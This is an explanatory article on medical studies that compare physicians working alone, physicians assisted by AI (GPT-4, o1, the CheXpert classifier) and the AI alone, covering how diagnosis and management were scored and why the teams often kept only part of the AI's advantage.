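# Physician-AI teams that perform worse than the AI alone

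## How a physician, an AI and the two together are compared

To find out whether AI improves medical decisions, researchers give the same cases to physicians with an AI system, to physicians without it, and to the AI system alone. In several such experiments, the AI alone diagnosed or planned treatment better than physicians without it, and also scored higher than physicians who could consult it. Sometimes the physicians with AI scored no better than those without it.

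A physician who copied every answer from an AI would score the same as the AI, and one who ignored every answer would score the same as when working alone. Real physicians accept some answers and override others without knowing in advance which are wrong, so the team can score lower than the AI alone even when the AI is more accurate than the physician.

### Three conditions, two claims

The comparison has three conditions. An unaided physician works without the AI under test, though usually with ordinary references such as web search or a medical handbook. An AI-assisted physician can see the AI's output or consult it, and gives the final answer; researchers often call this pair a team. "AI alone" means the AI's answers to the same cases, scored in the same way, with no physician changing them.

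Studies can compare assisted physicians with unaided physicians, to test whether assistance helps, or with the AI alone, to test whether the team beats the AI. The team can outperform either one without outperforming the other. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over the unaided person "human augmentation" and use "human-AI synergy" only for a team that outperforms both the person and the AI.

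Many researchers use "complementarity" for what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) argued for making it the goal, because earlier studies had credited AI explanations with improving teams in settings where the AI alone was significantly more accurate than the team. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property that a team has if it makes less error than both the human and the AI on the same cases. The team's answer may be one that neither the human nor the AI proposed at first.

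Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment from outside medicine in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone, which is called complementarity, on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it, but the experiment did not test this directly.

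Across 106 experiments in many fields, they found that the hotel-review pattern was the usual one. They measured differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed the better of the two solo performers by 0.23, and by 0.54 when the AI was the better one. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find newer experiments with generative AI and extract their data. In these, teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and trailed the better solo performer, by 0.35. Only 171 of the follow-up's 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so most of this literature can show that AI helps people but not whether people help the AI.

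Complementarity does occur in medicine. *HeartAgent* (2026) describes a test of a cardiology system on 100 clinical notes. The system's top three diagnoses included the correct one 59.7% of the time. Two cardiologists answering by consensus reached 65.0%, and the system's help raised their score by 12.3 percentage points. As with the birds, the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Two cardiologists are a very small sample.

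### The AI systems and the tests

The medical experiments use two kinds of AI. One is an image classifier, which takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray, and gives a probability for each disease on a fixed list. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed 227 radiologists the output of a classifier called CheXpert. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, labelled for fourteen common findings. The other kind is a large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which reads and writes text and which a physician can question in conversation.

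What "AI alone" means depends on whether the AI is a classifier or an LLM. A classifier shows every radiologist the same probabilities for a given X-ray, and researchers score those probabilities. An LLM's answer depends on the prompt. In the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers refined a prompt for the AI-alone condition, while the physicians wrote their own. A physician in such a trial may never have seen the answer that was scored for the AI alone.

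The tests also differ. In a radiology reader study, radiologists work through images of past patients on a screen much like the one they use at work. Agarwal and colleagues used 324 records from Stanford's hospitals and asked for a probability on a slider and a yes-or-no decision about follow-up. Language models are usually tested on vignettes, written patient cases that include the history, physical examination and laboratory results. Somebody has already interviewed the patient and decided what to include, so vignettes test reasoning separately from fact-gathering, and a high score is no evidence that the AI could have collected the facts itself.

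### How answers become scores

For yes-or-no questions, the basic measures are sensitivity, the proportion of diseased patients whom the reader flags, and specificity, the proportion of healthy patients whom the reader clears. Suppose a radiologist reads X-rays from 100 patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia. If the radiologist flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 healthy patients, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. Flagging patients more readily raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so a change in either may reflect only a change in how readily the reader flags patients.

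The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *A clinical decision support system for the diagnosis of probable migraine* reports an AUC of 0.983 for one headache program and 0.661 for another. One use of the slider is to collect the graded answers that an AUC needs, because a radiologist who answers only yes or no supplies a single point on the curve.

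Vignettes with open questions need a rubric, a list of what earns points. Goh and colleagues asked for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. Supporting findings, opposing findings, the final diagnosis and every next step could each earn up to two. Good reasoning earns points even when the final diagnosis is wrong, so a score of 75% does not mean that three quarters of the diagnoses were right. Points also depend on writing things down, which is easier for a language model than for a physician who has an hour for up to six cases.

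Two physicians graded each case without knowing which group it came from, and the AI's answers were mixed in with the others. The graders' agreement, measured as a weighted kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Goh and colleagues call that substantial and within the expected range for such studies.

All of these scores depend on a reference standard, the answer against which everyone is marked. For many chest conditions, no independent test can supply that answer. Radiologists can confirm an enlarged heart only by imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy, and when a definitive test exists, physicians order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability that each disease was present, and counted it as present if their average exceeded 0.5.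 For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 average 0.56, so the disease would count as present even though three of the five experts thought it unlikely.

"Accuracy" in such a study means agreement with a panel of experts. Agarwal and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the pooled opinion of several specialists, and they checked their results against other ways of building the standard. The panel also read the patients' clinical histories, which the AI never received. Where a history changed the experts' minds, a radiologist who had it could match them by using information the AI lacked.

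### Different physicians, or the same ones twice

In a between-person design, researchers randomly assign physicians to work with or without the AI, then compare the two groups. Goh and colleagues, for example, put 25 physicians in each group. No physician sees a case twice, so memory cannot distort the result. But physicians vary widely in skill, and with small groups that variation can hide a modest effect of the AI.

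In a within-person design, each physician works both with and without the AI. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer participants, which saves money when radiologists charge market rates. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) applies this design to a language model in a crossover study of 101 physicians. The main risk is carry-over, because physicians may remember a case or what the AI predicted for it, and they get faster with practice.

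Agarwal and colleagues dealt with carry-over in three ways. Some of their radiologists read a different set of patients under each condition, in random order. Others read the same sixty patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between encounters so that their memory of the cases could fade. A third group read fifty patients without the AI and then again with it. This order prevents the AI's predictions from influencing the unaided reading, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading each case a second time.

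### The share of the AI's advantage kept

When the AI alone outscores the unaided physician, one number shows how much of its lead survives in the team:

share kept = (assisted score − unaided score) ÷ (AI-alone score − unaided score)

In a hypothetical example, physicians score 60 unaided and 65 with the AI, while the AI alone scores 80. Assistance therefore gains 5 points of the AI's 20-point lead, a share of 25%. A share of 0% means that assistance made no difference, and 100% means that the team matched the AI. A negative share means that assistance made physicians worse, and a share above 100% means that the team outperformed the AI, which is called complementarity. In the hotel-review experiment, the share was 14 ÷ 18, or 78%.

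If those invented scores are counts of correct answers out of 100, the team got 15 fewer right than the AI alone. Perhaps the physicians corrected none of the AI's 20 errors and gave a wrong answer on 15 cases that it had right. They might equally have corrected 5 errors and gotten 20 of those cases wrong. The share is 25% either way, but the remedies would differ.

The share is misleading when the AI is weaker than the unaided physician. For the bird photographs it is about −113%, although the team did better than either the people or the AI alone. It is also unstable when the AI's lead is small. If unaided physicians score 78 and the AI scores 80, an assisted score of 79 gives a share of 50% and an assisted score of 77 gives −50%, but a two-point difference can easily be due to chance.

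A share should also use the same kind of average in its numerator and denominator. Trials often report each group's median score alongside a difference in means that is statistically adjusted for the particular physicians and cases. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the AI's median was 18 points higher than the unaided physicians', while the adjusted difference in means was 16 points.

The AI-alone score may also be based on few answers, even though an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on each of six cases, for eighteen answers in all. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unaided physicians ran from 2 to 30 percentage points, so any share calculated from that lead is only rough.

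### From Meehl to the first diagnostic programs

Researchers compared expert judgment with calculation long before these systems existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgment or a statistical rule predicts better when both use the same facts to choose among a few possible outcomes. He drew on about 20 studies. In the earliest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 parolees in Illinois by counting the favorable factors each had from a list of 21. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

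By 1996 the number of studies comparing clinicians with a rule had grown to 136. The rule was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were better in 8. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the rule used.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that the scoring method explains much of this record. If the future resembles the past and only the average counts, a rule fitted to past averages is nearly unbeatable. Meehl's counterexample was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will rightly overrule the statistical prediction. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but replied that one can still count how often their exceptions are correct. The same test applies to a physician who overrides an AI.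 However, Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, which language models now answer in vignette trials.

Meehl's comparison had only two conditions, judgment and formula. Grove and Meehl rejected as an evasion the objection that practitioners use both methods and that the two complement each other. They argued that a clinician still has to combine the facts of a case either by judgment or by formula. As a result, clinicians who use a formula to assist their judgment went largely unexamined.

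Medicine's best-known early test of diagnostic software also didn't measure how physicians performed with the software's help. For *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) had ten expert clinicians write up 105 difficult cases from actual patients, then entered the cases into four commercial programs. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but on average the experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant. The programs also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed but then judged worth considering. In an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Kassirer (1994) gave the field a C.

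Berner and colleagues concluded that such programs suit physicians who can use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. Five years later, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) studied how 108 physicians used one in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*. The physicians did better on cases where the program supplied better information, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when the program displayed it. The study had no control group, so it could not establish how much the program added to the physicians' unaided performance.

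Goh and colleagues used six of the 1994 cases in their trial of GPT-4. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data. The researchers updated the laboratory reporting and replaced telltale terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. They then scored physicians working alone, physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone on the same rubric.

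## The GPT-4 trials in diagnosis and treatment planning

In November and December 2023, Goh and colleagues tested whether physicians diagnose better with GPT-4 than with their usual references alone. They recruited 50 physicians from Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attending physicians and 24 were residents, who are still in training. All but six worked in internal medicine.

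The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to use ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, which ran GPT-4. Both groups could consult their usual resources, such as Google or the medical handbook UpToDate, but the control group could not use language models. The assisted group received no training in writing prompts and could use GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked. Each physician had an hour to work on up to six of the unpublished 1994 cases, with instructions to put quality ahead of finishing. The typical physician completed five, and the two groups completed 244 in total.

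Physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences among physicians and cases, assistance added 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, 18 points above unassisted physicians. The 2-point difference between assisted and unassisted physicians was 11% of that gap. Using the adjusted differences, it was 2 of 16 points, or about 13%.

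GPT-4 had no clear effect on the other outcomes either. Physicians with GPT-4 spent a median of 519 seconds on a case and those without it spent 565, a difference that could be due to chance. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so GPT-4 could have either raised or lowered the odds.

Transcripts survived for 22 of the 25 assisted physicians, and all 22 had used the chatbot. Of the 50 participants in both groups, 29 used language models less than once a month or had never tried one. Among more frequent users, the assisted group scored 5 points higher than the control group, and among the rest it scored half a point lower. With so few physicians in each subgroup, neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

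### How firm the result is

Goh and colleagues planned a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gain, so it could easily miss a smaller one. If GPT-4's true lead over unaided physicians was 16 points, the confidence interval for the effect of assistance is consistent with physicians gaining anywhere from −25% to 50% of that lead when they used GPT-4. The lead might also have been as small as 2 points, which would have left physicians almost nothing to gain.

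The comparison with GPT-4 alone was a secondary, exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not expect its result. Three answers by one model to the same case are not independent evidence, so the analysis treated all eighteen answers as the work of a single participant. This was sound, but it leaves the size of GPT-4's lead very uncertain. The published test also compared GPT-4 with the control group, not with the physicians who had access to GPT-4, so the large 16-point gap between those physicians' median score and GPT-4's has no confidence interval.

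The rubric may have favored GPT-4 as well. Findings for and against the three candidate diagnoses could earn up to twelve points, while the final diagnosis could earn only two. A physician who is sure of the answer has little reason to write out the evidence against a third possibility. GPT-4 therefore probably earned some of its 92% for writing thoroughly.

That objection explains GPT-4's high score better than it explains the physicians' failure to improve. The assisted group could have asked GPT-4 to list those findings and copied them. If they chose not to, they may have lost points that would have made no difference to a patient. The final diagnosis matters more to the patient, and it is uncertain whether GPT-4 improved it. When the researchers counted partly correct diagnoses as correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with a confidence interval from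 0.9 to 4.0.

Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that language models should diagnose patients without a physician's oversight. Clinicians had chosen and summarized the facts in every case, and the vignettes left out the setting a physician would be working in. A higher rubric score isn't evidence of better outcomes for patients.

### Prompting as an explanation

Goh and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in prompts. They based theirs on published advice about describing the task and its context, while the physicians had no such guidance. The researchers suggest training physicians to write prompts, or building tested prompts into hospital software.

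If this explanation is right, the trial provides little evidence about whether physicians would have accepted an answer that would score 92%. The explanation remains untested in the trial because no group of physicians received either the training or the researchers' prompt. In other studies, physicians did little of the prompting themselves and still performed worse than the AI alone.

The earliest study was by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, which came from Google and later appeared in *Nature*. They trained Google's PaLM 2 language model further on medical questions, conversations and summaries of patient records. Physicians used a chat window that already contained the patient's history and supplied a first question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. They could then ask follow-up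 questions, and typically asked two questions in all.

Twenty internists worked through 302 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic puzzles. Two internists read each report, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without consulting anything. One then revised their list using web search and other ordinary references, while the other could also use the language model.

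The main measure was how often a list of up to ten diagnoses contained the correct one. Physicians' lists did so in 33.6% of cases with no help, 44.4% with search and 51.7% with the model. The model alone reached 59.1%. Physicians using the model therefore gained 71% of the model's advantage over unaided physicians. (McDuff and colleagues also report 36.1% for physicians without the model, which would make the share 68%.) But the control group in the GPT-4 trial had search and handbooks, so the comparable baseline is the score with search, which gives 7.3 points out of 14.7, or 50%.

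Physicians kept much less of the advantage in choosing a leading diagnosis. The correct diagnosis came first on 24.3% of the lists physicians made with search, 25.2% of those they made with the model and 29.2% of the model's own. Physicians using the model therefore kept 18% of its advantage over physicians using search, not far from the 11% in the GPT-4 trial. The model seems to have helped physicians mainly by adding possibilities they had not considered, and it did little more than search to help them decide which was right.

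Part of the gap on the longer lists may come from their length. The researchers' prompt asked the model for ten diagnoses, while physicians who used it listed 7.6 on average, and a longer list has more chances to include the right answer. But the physicians scored lower despite seeing images and tables of laboratory results that the model never received. Some of the older reports also overlapped with the model's training text. The gap was smaller in a subset with no overlap, where the model alone scored 55.4% and assisted physicians scored 52.3%.

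*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) gave physicians fixed AI suggestions for difficult kidney cases. Physicians with the suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for physicians without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the suggestions closed about 51% of the gap between unaided physicians and GPT-5. The control group had no reference materials, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in practice. The AI rarely led physicians to abandon a correct answer. If the fixed suggestions were as good as the answers scored for GPT-5 alone, poor prompting by physicians cannot explain the remaining gap.

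### The trial on treatment decisions

Many of the same researchers ran a companion trial, which had a different result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested physicians on management, which means deciding which tests to order, how to treat, and when to wait. The trial began within a day of the diagnosis trial and ran until April 2024. It also used GPT-4, with physicians from the same three institutions.

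Management questions often have several defensible answers. Suppose a scan of a hospital patient happens to reveal a two-centimeter nodule in the upper part of a lung. Such a nodule is often cancerous, but the best next step also depends on the patient's circumstances. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy.

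For each of five cases, a panel of five physicians therefore wrote a rubric that gave credit for every answer they considered reasonable and deducted nothing for wrong answers. One case concerned a 72-year-old who developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder surgery. The rubric's 23 points covered the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the plan for monitoring after discharge. The paper prints one sample answer that earned 21 points and another that earned 8. Because the rubrics covered so much, a score of 40% was not a failing grade.

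The 92 physicians, 46 in each group, received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers after seeing new information. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone, answering each case five times, averaged 43.7%. In unadjusted averages, physicians with GPT-4 scored 7.3 points higher than those without it, which is 91% of the 8.0-point lead that GPT-4 alone had over physicians without it.

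However, GPT-4 had a much smaller advantage to keep. Its adjusted lead over the unaided physicians was 7.3 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 15.4, so the trial did not clearly establish that GPT-4 was better than they were. The trial also did not establish that the team and the AI were equal. They differed by 0.9 points, but either could have been ahead by 7 points or more.

The assisted physicians also spent longer on each case, about 13.4 minutes compared with 11.5. Slower physicians scored higher in both groups, by 0.6 points for each extra minute. Adjusting for time reduced the benefit of GPT-4 only slightly, to 5.4 points. Adjusting for the length of the answers reduced it to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7. The adjustment for length may remove some of the real benefit, since GPT-4 could help by giving physicians more good ideas to write down. But because the rubric never deducts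 points, some of the gain could also come from writing more.

Wrong answers lost no points, so a higher score could have hidden more dangerous advice. One reviewer, who did not know which group had written each response, rated all of them for potential harm. The reviewer judged 4.2% of the assisted responses and 2.9% of the others highly likely to cause harm, and 8.5% of the assisted responses and 11.4% of the others moderately likely to. The possible harm was severe in 7.7% of the assisted responses and 7.5% of the others. Based on this one person's ratings, GPT-4 didn't make the answers noticeably safer or more dangerous.

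### Why the two trials differed

The table lists the studies discussed so far that scored all three conditions. For McDuff and colleagues, "unaided" means physicians with search.

| Study | Measure | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Median rubric score | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis listed first | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% | 18% |
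| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in list of up to ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Nephrology trial | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues, management | Mean rubric score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

In the management trial, GPT-4 helped physicians with diagnosis as well as treatment. Some questions asked for a diagnostic judgment, such as what an unexpected lung nodule might be. Assisted physicians scored 12.1 points higher on those, roughly twice the gain on questions about management. This contradicts the reading of the two GPT-4 trials in which the model helps physicians with treatment but not with diagnosis.

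Prompting also doesn't explain why the physicians fell far behind GPT-4 in only one of the two trials. In both, the physicians got little or no instruction in writing prompts, while the researchers refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone.

Chance may account for some of the difference between the two trials' results. The 6.5-point gain on management falls within the diagnosis trial's interval of −4 to 8. The management trial was also larger (375 completed cases against 244), so it could better detect a modest effect. The two rubrics measure different things, so their points are not equivalent, but the estimates are still closer than "GPT-4 helped" and "GPT-4 did not help" suggest.

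GPT-4's own performance differed more sharply. It led unaided physicians by 18 points on the diagnosis cases and by 8 on the management cases, so a similar gain would have taken physicians much closer to it on management. Physicians also had more room to improve on the management cases. A physician with 36% of the available points can gain several by adding one sensible step that GPT-4 suggests, without giving up any they have already written, but accepting GPT-4's final diagnosis means giving up their own. This difference would fit the results of McDuff and colleagues, where the model lengthened physicians' lists but barely changed how often they put the right diagnosis first. This difference is only a partial explanation, because most of the points in the diagnosis trial also came from lists.

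Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have worked as a "time out" in which physicians considered the patient's circumstances. They noticed more expressions of empathy in the assisted group's answers. To separate the effect of the AI from that of the pause, they propose adding a group of physicians who stop to reconsider each case without an AI. How closely the physician and the AI collaborate may matter too. The nephrology paper cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians using structured workflows performed nearly as well as the AI alone.

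### A stronger model on the same cases

Physicians did about as well as GPT-4 on management, but the next generation of models outperformed them. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, on the cases from both GPT-4 trials. *Science* published the study in April 2026, sixteen months after it appeared as a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

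On the five management cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. The medians from the earlier trial were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. After adjustment, o1-preview led the physicians with GPT-4 by 41.9 points (interval 31.8 to 52.0). The rubric still did not penalize wrong answers, so longer answers could have raised a model's score, but length alone is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

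No physician in the study worked with o1-preview, so nobody knows how much of its lead a team would have kept. Physicians using GPT-4 kept 91% of that model's lead. To do the same with o1-preview, they would have had to score about 84%, more than double their score with GPT-4.

GPT-4 scored 92% on the six diagnosis cases, which left little room for improvement. The newer model scored 97%, a difference well within chance. Even its lead of about 19 points over physicians with GPT-4 was uncertain, with an interval from −2 to 39, because the model gave only one answer to each of the six cases. Cases on which models score this high can still show how far physicians fall short, but they are of little use for comparing strong models.

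In addition to vignettes, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. They gave the unedited text to the full version of o1 and to two attending internists. Each listed up to five diagnoses at three points: when the patient arrived, after an emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The limit of five prevented the model from gaining an advantage through longer lists.

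Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and for most lists said they could not tell whether the author was a person or an AI. At arrival, o1 named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the internists. At admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the internists. The model's lead was widest when the record contained the least information. These results make it hard to attribute the AI's advantage entirely to polished vignettes or generous rubrics.

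o1's results don't show that it could run an emergency department. Emergency physicians mostly decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient, and they can see and hear the patient. The comparison physicians were internists rather than emergency specialists. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at including the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. In *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur told eWeek that a model could name the right diagnosis and still recommend needless tests that put the patient at risk.

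### The average effect of assistance

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that assistance from language models improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy by an average Hedges' g of 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers later extended their search to June 2026. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the update covers 42 studies and estimates the effect at 0.22, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.27.

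Results varied considerably around the average, depending on the medical field and model. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. Prof. Valmed is a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. In a 2026 trial, physicians who used it worked faster on rheumatology cases but were no more accurate (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026).

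When planning the diagnosis trial, Goh and colleagues assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points. If that figure holds for both GPT-4 trials, the 2-point gain in the diagnosis trial is roughly a g of 0.12, and the 6.5-point gain in the management trial is roughly 0.40, well above the pooled effect of 0.22. In the diagnosis trial, the pooled effect would be a gain of 3.6 points. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, that trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a gain that small.

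The diagnosis trial is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 doesn't help physicians, and the pooled studies suggest that language models usually help a little. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. That lead converts to a g of about 1.0, between four and five times the average benefit of assistance in the pooled studies.

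## Radiologists who were shown AI predictions

Poor prompting may explain part of the gap in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, but it cannot affect image classifiers, which need no prompts. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists still gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023, and the figures below come from the August 2026 version.

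### How the experiment worked

The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring physician's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI never used this history. Radiologists therefore worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's predictions, and with both.

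A patient's history can resolve an ambiguous image. A white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read each patient's case only once, with fifteen cases under each condition. Another 33 read the same cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. Among the 33, seeing the AI's predictions in an earlier session did not bring later readings closer to those predictions, so memory probably had little influence.

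Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for American hospitals. The 33 who read every patient four times were staff radiologists at VinMec, a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools for radiology before. Before starting, everyone learned how the AI's accuracy compared with radiologists', looked at fifty example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust probably doesn't explain the results.

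The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white patch in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the middle of the chest). For each, the researchers measured how far the radiologist's probability was from the panel's verdict, counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%. A radiologist who gives 30% for a finding that the panel considered absent is off by 30 points.

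### No gain on average

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own reading reached 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' readings therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, so complementarity was possible.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Without them, their estimates differed from the AI's by about 21 points on average, and seeing the predictions reduced that difference by 18.3%. But their estimates came no closer to the panel's verdict. With neither the AI nor the clinical history, they were off by 22.6 points on average. Adding the AI increased this error by 0.3 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 1.1, while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Readings also took about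 4% longer with the AI.

This is stronger evidence of no benefit than the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, because even the most favorable end of the interval is an improvement of only half a point, about half the gain from the clinical history. The radiologists gained little or none of the AI's advantage.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent (a probability below 20%), but reduced it when the AI was uncertain (a probability in the middle of the range). Very few cases had predictions above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about those.

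The AI predictions helped radiologists who were unsure without them, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance of an airspace opacity, then sees an AI prediction of 40% and raises the estimate to 15%. If the finding is absent, the radiologist's error has tripled, from 5 points to 15. The panel considered only about 15% of the findings in the main analysis present, so a radiologist who confidently rules one out is usually right and has more accuracy to lose than to gain from an uncertain AI prediction. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%.

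Agarwal and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort the readings by how much the AI's prediction should have changed the radiologist's mind. In the quarter of readings where the AI should have helped, according to the model, seeing its prediction reduced the error by 9.5 points. In the other three quarters, seeing the prediction increased the error by 3 to 4 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost exactly cancel.

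A person who uses additional information correctly should not become less accurate on average. The researchers attribute the losses to mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

### Who benefits

About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. About half would appear to improve even if the AI had no effect on anyone, so this figure doesn't show that AI helps some radiologists more than others.

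Yu and colleagues published a secondary analysis of 140 of the radiologists in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 and found that the AI's effect varied substantially among them. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict who would benefit.

Weaker radiologists can seem to benefit more from AI than they do. A radiologist who happens to misread a case without the AI will probably do better on a second reading, whether or not the AI helps. To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the benefit from AI on another. The strong relationship between skill and benefit that they had found when using the same patients for both was no longer statistically significant.

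The accuracy of the individual prediction mattered more. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, it reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their errors by 17 points.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and found that calibration may also matter. Calibration is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches the share of answers they get right. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.5 percentage points more from the AI than equally accurate colleagues, and those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.7 points more than equally well-calibrated colleagues.

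It makes sense that people need both room to improve and a realistic idea of when they might be wrong. But the evidence is too weak for a hospital to choose who gets AI on this basis. When Martin repeated the analysis on a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither association was statistically significant.

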